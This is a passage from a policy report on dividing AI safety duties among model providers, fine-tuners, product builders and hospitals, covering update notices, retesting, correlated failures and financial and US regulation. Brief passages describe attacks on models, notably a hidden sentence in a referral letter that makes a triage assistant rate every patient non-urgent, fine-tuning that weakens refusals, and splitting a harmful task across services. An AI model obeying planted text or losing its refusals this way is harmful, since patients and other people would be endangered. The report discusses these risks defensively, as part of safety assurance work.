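Eight of the nine providers published release notes, but Abraham and Bucknall found that only two flagged changes relevant to safety. They propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a large shift in a model's abilities or refusals, updated documents after a smaller measurable drift, and a disclosure within a fixed period after a change to a component such as the system prompt or a content filter. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

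Notice of component changes would help builders most, because a new filter can change a product's behaviour even when the model stays the same. But a provider can give notice only of changes it knows about, and Anthropic did not know about its server faults when they began. Too many notices would also burden small builders, who could not investigate every one. A notice would be more useful if it listed the safety claims and conditions of use that the change might affect.

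#### Retesting by the deployer

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the firm using a model set its own conditions for accepting an update. The firm would write down measurable requirements, group its tests by type of risk and block any version that failed a group. The tests are grouped because an overall score could hide a serious decline in one area. For the triage assistant, more accurate ratings of minor injuries could hide less accurate ratings of chest pain.

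Their trial was small, with 25 prompts run by hand on seven Claude models. Once, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. They suggest that the model was silently changed, but ordinary variation could also explain the failure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions, the same version gave a different answer when asked again in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A deployer has to measure this normal variation before it can recognise a real change.

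Preparing the tests takes the most work. If two doctors each spent five minutes deciding the correct rating for each of 3,000 notes, they would need 500 hours in total. The hospital could reuse the notes for later versions, and hospitals with similar patients could share them. The hospital's contract should also give it the provider's permission to run the tests, because six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

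Cheap monitoring can show when to run the full tests. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks of one of the services they monitored would cost about $0.52 a year. But a deployer can refuse a bad update only if the old version is still available, so retesting works best with fixed versions.

#### Change plans agreed beforehand

Medical device makers can get some changes approved before they make them. In the United States, a maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to FDA. FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

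1. **The planned changes**, such as retraining the software on data from more hospitals.
2. **The method**, including the data, the tests, the results that the new version must achieve and how the maker will release it.
3. **The effects**, meaning the benefits and risks of the changes and how the method deals with those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act similarly exempts changes assessed beforehand, and according to CERRE, this exemption can cover systems that continue to learn after sale.

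A plan should measure every version against the original assessment, because small changes can add up over repeated updates. Suppose the plan for the triage assistant lets each update raise the share of under-rated urgent patients by 0.2 percentage points over the previous version. After five updates, the share could rise from 2% to 3%. If nurses caught nine in ten of these errors, three in 1,000 urgent patients would end up in the wrong queue, which is the most that the builder's claim allows. A sixth update could then break the claim while still complying with the plan.

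The builder also cannot describe in advance how a model provider will change its next model. It can promise not to adopt a new model until it has run a fixed set of tests, but again it needs the old version to stay available while it runs them. In Schnurr's hospital, the plan covered only System A. A better plan would have required the provider to ask which other systems used its ratings and to test the update with them.

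#### Provider checks on fine-tuning

When a firm fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the provider can inspect the training data and test the result before releasing it to the firm. Inspection may catch openly harmful material, but it probably would not have caught the harmless datasets that Qi and colleagues used. Testing the finished model is more useful. The provider already has its original safety tests, so it could run them before and after fine-tuning and give the firm both sets of results.

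The firm may not want the provider to read confidential medical text during these checks, and a legitimate medical model might fail a crude test because it discusses overdoses. Strict checks could also drive away customers with harmless uses. Once a provider has published a model's weights, it cannot check what others do with them, so the modifier would have to run the tests. The provider could make this easier by publishing a short set of tests with the weights.

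#### When a fixed version needs an urgent fix

A model version that is never updated keeps its faults as well as its good behaviour. Suppose a researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in a referral letter makes the triage assistant rate every patient as non-urgent, and the model provider has a corrected version ready the same day. If the builder installs it immediately, the 3,000 test results no longer support the safety case. If the builder spends six weeks retesting first, someone may exploit the flaw in the meantime.

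The hospital could avoid both risks for a while by having nurses rate patients without the assistant. This only works if nurses keep the skill to do so and the hospital has enough of them on each shift.

The builder could meanwhile block the hidden sentence with a filter outside the model, which would probably change less of the assistant's behaviour than a new model would. It could also retest the new version in stages. If it passed 300 tests for ignored chest pain without a failure, the builder could claim a failure rate below about 1%. That might justify using it in one or two hospitals where a second nurse checked every rating. The builder could release it more widely after completing all 3,000 tests. A gradual release would also limit the damage if the fix was faulty, as the CrowdStrike update was.

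The firms should agree on these steps in their contract, before an emergency. The contract could let the provider replace a fixed version without the usual notice only when a serious flaw needs urgent correction, and require the provider to tell the builder immediately what has changed. The hospital should decide whether to keep using the assistant in the meantime, because the provider cannot see how many patients are waiting or how many nurses are on duty.

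## Risks that appear only across many deployments

A faulty model update can reach every customer of that model on the same day. Each customer's safety case covers only its own use, so every case can be sound without anyone having argued that the total risk is acceptable. This risk can build up among organisations that have no dealings with one another, unlike an interface hazard on the railway.

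### How a shared cause changes the risk

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the triage assistant, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that closes its emergency department for a day. On average, ten hospitals will close in a year (1,000 × 0.01). But the average conceals how the closures are spread over time:

| Cause of the failures | A typical year | The worst that could plausibly happen | Average per year |
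|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital fails for its own reasons | About 10 closures | About 25 closures | 10 |
| A tenth of each hospital's risk comes from a shared cause | About 9 closures | All 1,000 close together, one year in 1,000 | 10 |
| All the risk comes from a shared cause | No closures | All 1,000 close together, one year in 100 | 10 |

In the first row, 4 to 16 hospitals close in about 96 years out of 100, and the chance that 100 or more close in the same year is effectively zero. In the last row, no hospital closes for decades and then they all close at once. Each hospital could write the same safety case in all three situations, because its own risk is always 1%.

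Hospital closures can do more harm when they happen together, even if the average number of closures is the same. If ten scattered hospitals close, ambulances can take their patients to neighbouring ones. A hospital might reasonably rely on this in its safety case, but the assumption fails if its neighbours use the same AI assistant and close on the same day.

A provider with many customers needs a stricter limit on shared failures than any one customer would set for itself. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model and each accepts a 1% annual risk of closing. If the public would tolerate all of them closing together only once in 1,000 years, shared causes could account for at most 0.1 percentage points of that 1%. No hospital can work out this limit without knowing how many others depend on the same model.

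### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their Windows computers. TechTarget reported that CrowdStrike sent out a faulty channel file on 19 July 2024. Channel files tell the software how to recognise new kinds of attack. This one made the computers crash, and many could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but its customers' staff then had to repair many computers by hand.

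The crash grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and disrupted healthcare and banking, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025) puts the banking sector's losses at $1.15 billion.

In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the scale of the disruption to the many CrowdStrike customers that ran critical services. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

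An airline assessing the software beforehand would have asked how often it failed and how quickly staff could recover. The airline could have delayed new versions of the main program, but not updates to channel files. It also had no duty to find out whether its airports and its bank used the same product, and no easy way to do so.

Everyone could see that the computers had crashed, but if an AI model made the same poor judgement for a thousand customers, each might see only a few odd results.

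### People whom every employer rejects

Hiring provides some of the best evidence, because many employers screen applicants with software from the same few suppliers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All used pymetrics, a company that asked applicants to play online games and used the results to recommend whom to consider. It trained its models on the game results of employers' existing staff.

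Pymetrics' models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and employers rarely looked further at those applicants. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. If each decision had been independent and every position equally selective, about 0.02% (0.418¹⁰) would have been. This baseline is rough because positions vary in selectivity, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more total rejections than chance would produce.

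Some of the overlap was built into the system. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by any other that used the same model. Even where the models differed, 12 of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against someone at many employers during that time.

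The researchers ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have been recommended by at least one. This rules out the explanation that the rejected applicants were unsuitable for every job, though it does not show that they were suitable for the jobs they wanted. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions before fewer than 0.1% were rejected from all of them, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

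The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the rate of total rejection was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But the applicants were invented and had broadly similar qualifications, so the companies had less reason to reject the same people.

No employer could have discovered the pattern from its own records, because it did not know what had happened to its applicants elsewhere. An employer could honestly argue that its screening was fair while contributing to a result it would not have chosen.

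### Whether using different models helps

Employers could try to avoid this by using different models, but that helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, the corresponding figures were 42% and about 13%.

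Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to agree more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer that bought both as a precaution would have gained very little.

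These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two very accurate models might seldom be wrong together. But such agreement matters a great deal when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they approved mistakes they shared.

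Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter:

| How 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants who get no interview |
|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a language model chosen at random | About 20% |
| All with the same model | 75% |

The first figure is 0.75²⁰, and the last follows from the set-up because every firm would interview the same people. The firms offer an average of five interviews per applicant in every row, so only the distribution changes, as with the hospitals.

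Firms that judge applicants well should agree to some extent, so random ranking is not the ideal. Getting an interview also does not mean getting a job. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work in which having all firms share a model leaves the number of people who find a job about the same and gives those with offers more choice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and casts doubt on the claim that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that every employer will exclude the same people. It also finds arguments on both sides about applicants' control over their prospects, since a single algorithm may be harder to satisfy through honest effort but easier to game.

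The pymetrics data make that doubt hard to sustain when a single supplier does the screening, though they do not show whether rejected applicants stayed out of work longer. Screening may also be unfair between applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases in language models make some applicants more likely than others to be rejected by every employer.

### Who could see the total

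Someone can divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and send them to different services. Every service could then act as its safety case describes without anyone assessing the combined result.

The model provider knows how many customers use each version and can see the traffic on its own servers, so it could easily calculate how many hospitals a faulty update would reach. But it rarely learns what happened to the patients, and it cannot see requests sent to its competitors or count the users of a model whose weights it has published. EU rules for models with systemic risk would probably not require the provider to assess triage errors.

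A shared database could reveal faults too small for any single hospital to notice. Suppose each hospital sees 3,000 urgent patients a year and puts six of them in the wrong queue, and an update adds one more. A hospital that counted seven errors would attribute the extra one to chance, because the number often varies by two or three from year to year. Across 1,000 hospitals, the total would rise from 6,000 to 7,000, which would stand out clearly because chance alone would usually change it by less than 200.

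Financial firms in the EU already report serious technology incidents to their regulators. The first annual report on these incidents found that outside suppliers caused a third of the failures, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a supplier. Calculating either figure required records from more than one bank.

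An incident database would miss the extra triage errors, however, because no hospital would recognise its seventh error as an incident. Hospitals would also have to report routine error counts and the model version they were using. Totals can also mislead. Across all positions, pymetrics' models selected Black applicants at 90% of the rate for white applicants, which is above the 80% level that American guidelines use as a warning sign. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found that about one in ten had a significant disparity, with a ratio below 80%. Whoever runs the database therefore needs results for each deployer as well as the total.

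A regulator can compel companies to supply this information, and it can act on what it finds. Financial regulators have recently gained such powers over technology suppliers.

### How financial regulators oversee shared suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three EU financial authorities used these registers to find the suppliers the sector depends on most. They considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers could respond before the authorities made a final decision.

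In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical. They include cloud, data centre and network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among them. A lead overseer can inspect a designated company, demand information from it and issue recommendations.

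Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which the Treasury designates and three financial regulators oversee. The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

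British regulators can make and enforce rules for these suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They can also ask for reports on a supplier's inner workings, according to Claims Journal (2024). During a major incident, a supplier must keep regulators and its customers informed, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Under both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for managing risks from their suppliers.

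#### Whether the regimes cover AI developers

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but the British designations cover only the services the financial system depends on.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). One of DORA's oversight directors indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable. Companies can also volunteer for designation (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*).

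British financial firms already depend heavily on other companies' AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found it in 53% of their "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

Designating AI developers would address only part of the problem. The British regime focuses on the resilience of a supplier's services, meaning whether they keep working and how quickly they recover. A regulator might therefore examine what would happen if a model became unavailable to every bank at once, but it would have less reason to examine whether a model that was working normally wrongly rejected the same loan applicants at every bank. Hospitals would need a separate regime, since these regimes cover only finance.

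The registers are probably the easiest part to copy. A health regulator could require each hospital to record which models its products use, including models that its suppliers bought from someone else. If hundreds of emergency departments depended on the same model, the regulator could then identify that model before it failed.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Privacy is a serious objection to pooling detailed records, though less so to pooling totals. Hospitals could report counts of their triage errors without sending anyone's notes. But finding applicants whom every employer rejects requires a way to track them between employers, such as pymetrics' applicant numbers. Detecting discrimination also requires sensitive information such as race, which about 60% of the applicants in that study had not given. Tracing a harmful task across several AI services would be even more intrusive, because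 someone would have to link one person's requests across different companies.

A supplier may also not want its competitors to know who its customers are, and a register of which hospitals depend on which model would help an attacker choose a target. The EU authorities dealt with this by publishing the list of critical suppliers without the registers behind it. Researchers can work under similar restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues signed non-disclosure agreements covering pymetrics' proprietary information, but the company could not edit or veto their findings.

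Overseeing suppliers requires skilled staff and funding. PayTechLaw put the EU's team at about 30 supervisors for the 19 designated companies. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The British government expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, which limits the expense but leaves the rest without direct oversight.

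More staff would not necessarily give regulators more influence. When the EU published its Dora third-party list, some risk managers questioned how far the regime could reach American companies, even though the list included some of their EU subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). The same difficulty would arise with the largest American AI developers. A regulator that could not make a developer change its model could still warn the hospitals that relied on the model, if the regulator had a register of them.

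## The dispute over placing duties upstream or downstream

Financial regulators now supervise some shared technology suppliers directly, but banks remain responsible for how they use those suppliers. For AI in general, writers and lawmakers still disagree about how to divide duties between the organisation that trains a model and those that modify, sell or use it.

### Five principles and three hazards

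Most of the arguments appeal to one or more of five principles for deciding who should hold a duty. The first three are control, knowledge and ability. They assign the duty, respectively, to the party that can change or stop whatever causes the harm, the party that could foresee it, and the party with the staff, money and technical access to do the work. Under the fourth principle, benefit, whoever profits from a product should deal with its dangers, much as polluters should pay to clean up. Economists add a fifth, that the duty should go to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

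Suppose three things go wrong with the triage assistant:

- **Help with a weapon.** A member of staff gets the assistant to explain how to make a chemical weapon, because the medical fine-tuning weakened the original model's refusals.
- **A wrong triage score.** The assistant underrates an 85-year-old who is having a heart attack, and the nurse doesn't notice.
- **A leaked record.** The assistant repeats part of a real patient's record, which the fine-tuning firm had included in its medical text.

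| Principle | Help with a weapon | Wrong triage score | Leaked record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fine-tuning firm, whose training weakened the refusals | Fine-tuning firm for the rating, hospital for the nurse's check | Fine-tuning firm, which chose the text |
| Knowledge | Model provider, which tests for dangerous abilities | Split: the fine-tuning firm knows the error rate for each age group, the hospital knows its patients' ages | Fine-tuning firm, which can search the text for names |
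| Ability | Model provider, which employs specialists | Fine-tuning firm, which can retrain the model | Fine-tuning firm, perhaps with the provider's help |
| Benefit | Every firm that sells the model or a product built on it | Builder and hospital | Fine-tuning firm |
| Lowest cost | Builder, by making the assistant show only a rating | Depends on how many hospitals use it | Fine-tuning firm, by removing names before training |

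The principles place the duty to address the chemical-weapons risk on different companies. The product's builder has the cheapest remedy, but it would protect only this product, and other companies may build on the same fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning firm caused the weakness but probably has no experts on chemical weapons. The original model's provider could give the firm a set of safety tests, which the firm would have to run after every round of training.

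The cheapest remedy for the wrong score depends on how many hospitals use the product. Suppose the fine-tuning firm could correct the error with extra training for £600,000, and that having a second nurse check the oldest patients would prevent as much harm for £15,000 a year at each hospital. With ten hospitals, the checks would cost £150,000 a year and would match the cost of the training after four years. With 1,000 hospitals, they would cost £15 million a year.

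Under almost every principle, the fine-tuning firm is responsible for the leaked record. But if a former employee had read the record through an account that the hospital forgot to close, the hospital would be responsible under most of them. A law that made one party responsible for all privacy failures would therefore hold the wrong party responsible for some of them.

Benefit is the least useful principle for deciding who should make a safety argument, because a firm can profit from a product without knowing anything about a particular hazard. It is more useful for deciding who should pay. For instance, a model provider could help fund tests that only hospitals can run.

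### Dividing each duty by role

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses four of these principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He concludes that organisations that train models should have duties of transparency and general safety, while those that adapt or use a model should manage the risks of their particular setting. A hospital, for example, can foresee that its doctors may rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool, and can train them not to.

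On this view, several parties can share one duty. To make a high-risk system accurate, the model provider trains a robust model and discloses its known limits, the builder tests it for the intended application, and the deployer monitors how well it works. If it is unclear whether the provider or a fine-tuning firm should fix a problem, Teichmann would ask who controls that aspect of the model and can fix it.

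Answering that question settles the leaked-record case but not the weapon case, where control and capability would place the duty on different firms. Teichmann argues that the principles work together and does not rank them. He suggests that a small firm fine-tuning an open model for a niche use might only have to document the model's limits and test that use, leaving basic improvements to the original provider. This division is sensible for accuracy, but it would not catch cases where fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

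Teichmann also accepts lighter duties for providers that publish their models' weights, because they give up control over later use. However, these providers still have control before publication, when it matters most. They can test how easily others could remove the safeguards, then decide whether to publish.

The software industry group BSA divides duties similarly in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, according to what each company can know. According to BSA, developers know how they built a model but generally not how customers use it. Integrators, which build models into applications, know what they changed. Deployers know how the system is used, can arrange human oversight and receive complaints. BSA compares this division to privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on another company's instructions.

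BSA represents software companies, which would have fewer duties if the law limited those duties to what they already know. It describes the chain accurately, but what a company knows can change. The triage builder doesn't know the error rate for patients over 80 because the fine-tuning firm hasn't disclosed it, and a law could require disclosure. Limiting duties to present knowledge would also give companies a reason not to ask questions.

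### Starting with the original developer

Williams and colleagues focus on firms that modify models. They define modification broadly, to include fine-tuning and adding software that lets a model use tools. In research they cite, most of the modification techniques studied raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

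There are also a great many modifiers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verified cases of modifiers causing harm are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. They compare three approaches:

| Approach | Main advantages | Main costs |
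|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | A regulator can act directly against a firm that makes a model dangerous | Thousands of firms to supervise, many of them small; some could not find or fix the risks they created |
| Regulate original developers | Fewer firms, with more resources; many already restrict or monitor modification | Developers may ban useful changes or watch customers too closely; most controls fail once the weights are public |
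| Rely on liability law and voluntary guidance | No new regulatory regime; liability can cover unforeseen harms | Victims may struggle to prove fault; firms can ignore guidance |

Regulating only the original developer would also leave a loophole. If the law barred a developer from training on certain dangerous data, it could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone as a minimum. They say governments that regulate original developers should require them to identify which modifications would raise risk too much and to add safeguards where feasible, such as a margin in the developer's safety case to allow for later improvements. Governments should also monitor harm from modified models and regulate modifiers directly if these measures prove insufficient.

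#### Which modifiers the rules would cover

The direct rules they sketch would apply only to changes to models that the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if it intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or if it had other reasons to believe that its change might create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large increase in the model's ability to perform dangerous tasks, or heavy use of computing power.

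The modifier would then have to register with the regulator, describe the change, and show either that the change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier had dealt with the risk. One way to show that the risk was still acceptable would be to show that the change left the original safety case materially intact, but a modifier could not easily do this without seeing the relevant parts of that safety case.

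The fine-tuning firm in the triage chain might escape these rules. It did not mean to weaken the refusals, and it would not know that it had unless it ran the provider's tests. A firm that avoided testing could therefore deny knowledge more easily than one that tested and found a problem. The rules would work better if the developer had to list the changes that require a retest, so that making such a change alone created the duty. Williams and colleagues already suggest treating a developer's warning as one of the triggers.

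### Judging safety where people use the system

McDermid and colleagues argue that nobody can assess a system's benefits and risks without knowing its context. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomous functions before they start work.

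Developers' tests have sometimes found that attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time, whereas safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether that success rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used, which developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out.

They do not conclude that the hospital should argue everything. They propose a set of linked safety cases, and their scheme would divide the triage case roughly as follows:

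| Part of the argument | What it would cover | Likely author |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Whether the benefits justify the risks, and whether the assistant is fair and respects privacy | Hospital and builder, with patients or a regulator |
| Whole system | Hazards in the emergency department, human oversight and other precautions | Builder and hospital |
| Model for a specific purpose | How well the fine-tuned model rates patients | Fine-tuning firm |
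| General-purpose model | Dangerous abilities, and the safeguards against them | Model provider |

The provider's part of the safety case would have to contain information the other parties could use. McDermid and colleagues suggest general descriptions of how models go wrong, which other engineers could turn into specific hazards. For example, a provider might warn that its model becomes less reliable when inputs differ from its training data. The maker of a self-driving car would ask whether German road signs differ from French ones, and the builder of a triage tool would ask whether nurses at a new hospital use different abbreviations. McDermid and colleagues regard the method for deriving specific hazards from general descriptions as a subject for research. They also warn that engineers cannot do such analysis by hand at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI.

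Regulators could divide the work in a similar way. A maritime regulator would assess AI that plans a ship's voyage, but it has neither the powers nor the staff to consider risks outside shipping. A national AI regulator would cover direct uses of general-purpose models and dangers that span several industries, and would advise the specialist regulators. A health regulator would deal with the wrong triage score, and the AI regulator with the risk that the underlying model will help with weapons. Judging everything in context is difficult because instructions for a weapon are as dangerous from a triage assistant as from any other product, and this division is a reasonable answer to that problem.

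#### Recording who is responsible for what

Linked safety cases still need a way to show which tasks belong to nobody. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, provide a notation for this. Each entry records that a person, organisation or AI system is responsible for a decision, an action or an omission, and in what sense:

- **Role responsibility** is a task or obligation that comes with a position.
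- **Causal responsibility** means having contributed to what happened.
- **Legal responsibility** includes having to pay compensation or face punishment.
- **Moral responsibility** here means having to justify one's conduct when asked, which does not always imply blame.

An AI system can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. The engineers first draw a diagram of everyone's planned tasks, then mark how each task could fail, such as "late" or "insufficient", and trace who would bear the consequences.

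The team tried this on a tool that predicts whether people with type 2 diabetes will develop further illnesses. In its training records, patients from less deprived backgrounds outnumbered those from more deprived ones by 20 to 1. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the others. Clinic staff had kept these records to treat patients, so nobody had the job of making them suitable for training AI.

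The diagram showed that a doctor who trusted a bad prediction caused by the bias could take the blame for it. Ryan and colleagues call someone in this position a "liability sink". They added the task of compensating for the bias and assigned it to the AI developer, which had the necessary skills. The doctor would also learn that the tool was less reliable for some patients, and so have better grounds to overrule it.

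The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen without such a record. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and warned the safety driver too late, and Uber had not adequately monitored whether the driver was paying attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the distracted driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

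Engineers can use the notation to find gaps, but they still have to choose a principle for deciding who should fill them. Ryan and colleagues have not tested it on a real safety case or in a formal study with practitioners, and they exclude general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Two of the team, McDermid and Habli, also helped propose the linked safety cases, so the two proposals are best read as parts of one approach.

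### What American lawmakers have chosen

American legislators have mostly made the original developer responsible for catastrophic risks, but Colorado has split responsibility between developers and deployers for automated decisions about individuals.

#### California's vetoed bill and its successors

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. A firm that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would itself have become a developer. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that the modified version did not cause or enable catastrophic harm.

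The medical fine-tuning described earlier used 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/40,000 of what California's threshold would have required. For a model that only just qualified under California's rules, that threshold would have been close to the EU's indicative one-third test. For larger models, the EU threshold rises with the compute used in the original training, while California's would have stayed the same.

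Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a paper by the technology industry group CCIA, he was concerned that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the bills that followed in 2025 focused on transparency and dropped the liability for developers.

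Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in 2025. New York's RAISE Act has also become law, and AI Law Tracker gives its date as 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

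These laws bring developers closer to explaining their safety decisions in public, but only for very large harms. SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes such as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The law probably wouldn't cover an assistant that harmed patients one at a time, or a single leaked record.

#### Colorado's split between developer and deployer

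Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have come closest to requiring a safety case from both developers and deployers. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on both for high-risk systems, and also called for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law never took effect. Critics said it would stifle innovation, and after a federal lawsuit challenged it, the attorney general decided not to enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

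The replacement, SB 26-189, became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It applies to technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in fields including jobs, housing, lending and healthcare. Developers of this technology must supply information to the deployers that use it (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

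The deployer's duties are mainly to the person affected. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the deployer must announce that it uses such technology. After an unfavourable decision, it must describe in plain language what part the technology played, and the person can ask how to correct wrong data.

Colorado also voids contract clauses in which one party agrees to cover the other party's liability for its own discriminatory acts with this technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A developer with strong bargaining power therefore cannot make a small deployer pay for the developer's discrimination.

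Part of the act might not apply to the triage assistant, because the act makes special provision for medical devices that the FDA regulates and for organisations covered by federal health privacy law. Enforcement may also be light at first. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, published draft rules in October 2026 and indicated that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind the attorney general, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

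California's separate rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, and apply only if technology substantially replaces human decisions. Zweifel-Keegan lists what counts as human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A nurse who confirmed every rating without reading it would fail this test, so purely nominal review does not count.

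#### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

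| Proposal | Main difference | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards; independent organisations verify models | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations verify models | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; models must meet government standards | Discussion draft |

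The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, bringing back the developer liability that state legislators dropped after the SB 1047 veto. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The White House has acted sooner, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

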